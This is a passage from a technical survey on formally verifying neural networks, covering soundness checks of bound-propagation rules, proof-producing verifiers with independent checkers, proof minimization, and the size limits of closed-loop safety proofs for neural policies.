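Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of rounds depends on the network. The user therefore supplies an inductive invariant that the current expression is a valid bound on the neuron after every round. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each round preserves it.

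Checking a ReLU rule took about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds in the existing verifiers that the paper examines. Checking the rule for affine layers with up to 2,048 neurons took 541 seconds for boxes, 855 for DeepZ and 890 for DeepPoly. Each check needs to be run only once, and the result holds for networks with any number of layers within the size limit. The tool also detected errors that the researchers inserted at random.

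ProveSound checks the rules as written in ConstraintFlow, using exact real arithmetic. It does not check the libraries that implement them, so a proof of the DeepPoly rules does not rule out a programming or rounding error in a particular implementation of DeepPoly. The experiments also leave out smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, for which the solver queries may be undecidable.

### Checking each result

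Another approach is to make the verifier produce a proof that a simpler program can check. Earlier, branch and bound proved that

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

is below 2.5 when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Let x₃ and x₄ be the inputs of the two ReLUs. To check the case where both nodes are active, suppose instead that y ≥ 2.5. The network gives three equations:

y − x₃ − x₄ = 0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂ = 0 and x₄ − x₁ + x₂ = 0.

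Adding them gives y − 2x₁ = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5, a contradiction. The proof for this case is the list of multipliers, (1, 1, 1). Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The verifier may need to solve a linear program to find them, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

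A complete proof is a tree of cases with such a list at every leaf. It also includes lemmas for bounds that the verifier derived through a ReLU, such as ReLU(x₄) ≤ 2 from x₄ ≤ 2. Verifiers store many lemmas that turn out to be unnecessary, which makes the proofs very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that trace which lemmas the final contradictions use and delete the rest. The best method reduced average proof size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%, depending on the benchmark, and added 7–20% to verification time.

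The checker must itself be reliable. It is feasible to prove a small checker correct, which is close to impossible for a mature verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the built-in checker of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have therefore written a separate checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language that supports exact calculation and correctness proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network verification with its own proof of correctness.

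Independent checking has found errors. *PICID* (2025) presents a verifier that writes proofs in a format outside programs can read. An outside checker rejected its proofs for two queries. In another case, PICID reported that a property held although Marabou had found a counterexample, and the proof contained a step the checker could not confirm. On queries where the property held, producing proofs in this format took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long as producing them in Marabou's native format.

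Many fast verifiers first replace the network with a smaller one that over-approximates it, but existing proof-producing tools do not support this step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One shows that the smaller network has the property, and the other shows that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original.

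In an example from Elboher and colleagues, the smaller network omits three hidden neurons with ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], whose weights into the output are 1, 1 and −5. Interval arithmetic shows that their combined contribution lies in [−0.55, −0.45], so the smaller network adds this interval to the output. The checker can repeat the calculation from the original weights. Elboher and colleagues expected the method to produce smaller proofs, but they had not yet implemented it or measured its overhead.

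*TorchLean* (2026) moves part of the verifier into Lean, a theorem prover. It includes interval analysis, which is proved sound, and a basic form of CROWN's linear bounds. For tighter bounds, it checks certificates from untrusted outside verifiers. All these methods check only results about the network, so a closed-loop proof also needs a checked argument about the plant, such as the KeYmaera X proofs that VerSAILLE uses.

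### The size of the policies proved so far

Verifiers can handle fairly large networks when checking single decisions. Singh and colleagues tested the ProveSound rules for layers of up to 8,192 neurons, or about 67 million weights per layer, and report that existing verifiers rarely go beyond that size.

Closed-loop proofs cover much smaller policies. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, the networks had at most about a thousand neurons in five hidden layers. The longest proofs covered 500 decisions for one system and 40 seconds for another, both from reduced sets of starting states.

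These figures are only a rough guide to the limits because, according to Marzari and colleagues, multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. The neural policies proved safe for all time using template polyhedra and predicate abstraction were even smaller, with at most 64 nodes in each of two hidden layers.

Recurrent policies are harder to verify because they carry a hidden state from one decision to the next, and only some hidden states can result from a real sequence of observations. A box around the possible hidden states may include many that never occur, and any of these can cause a false alarm. Most existing methods avoid the problem by analysing single decisions or a fixed number of steps.

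Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are even harder to analyze. Their attention layers multiply computed values by each other, so the analysis loses precision where an ordinary layer would be affine and therefore exact. The survey's comparison of tools includes one entry for transformers, which covers the robustness of single decisions. Marzari and colleagues do not consider it ready for reinforcement learning policies.

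Their survey describes no closed-loop safety proof for a language-model policy or a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Such a proof may exist elsewhere, but it would have to overcome several of the problems above at once. Five hidden layers of 200 neurons have about 160,000 weights between them, while language models commonly have billions. The proof would also need a model of the camera images and a precise definition of safety for every instruction the robot might receive.
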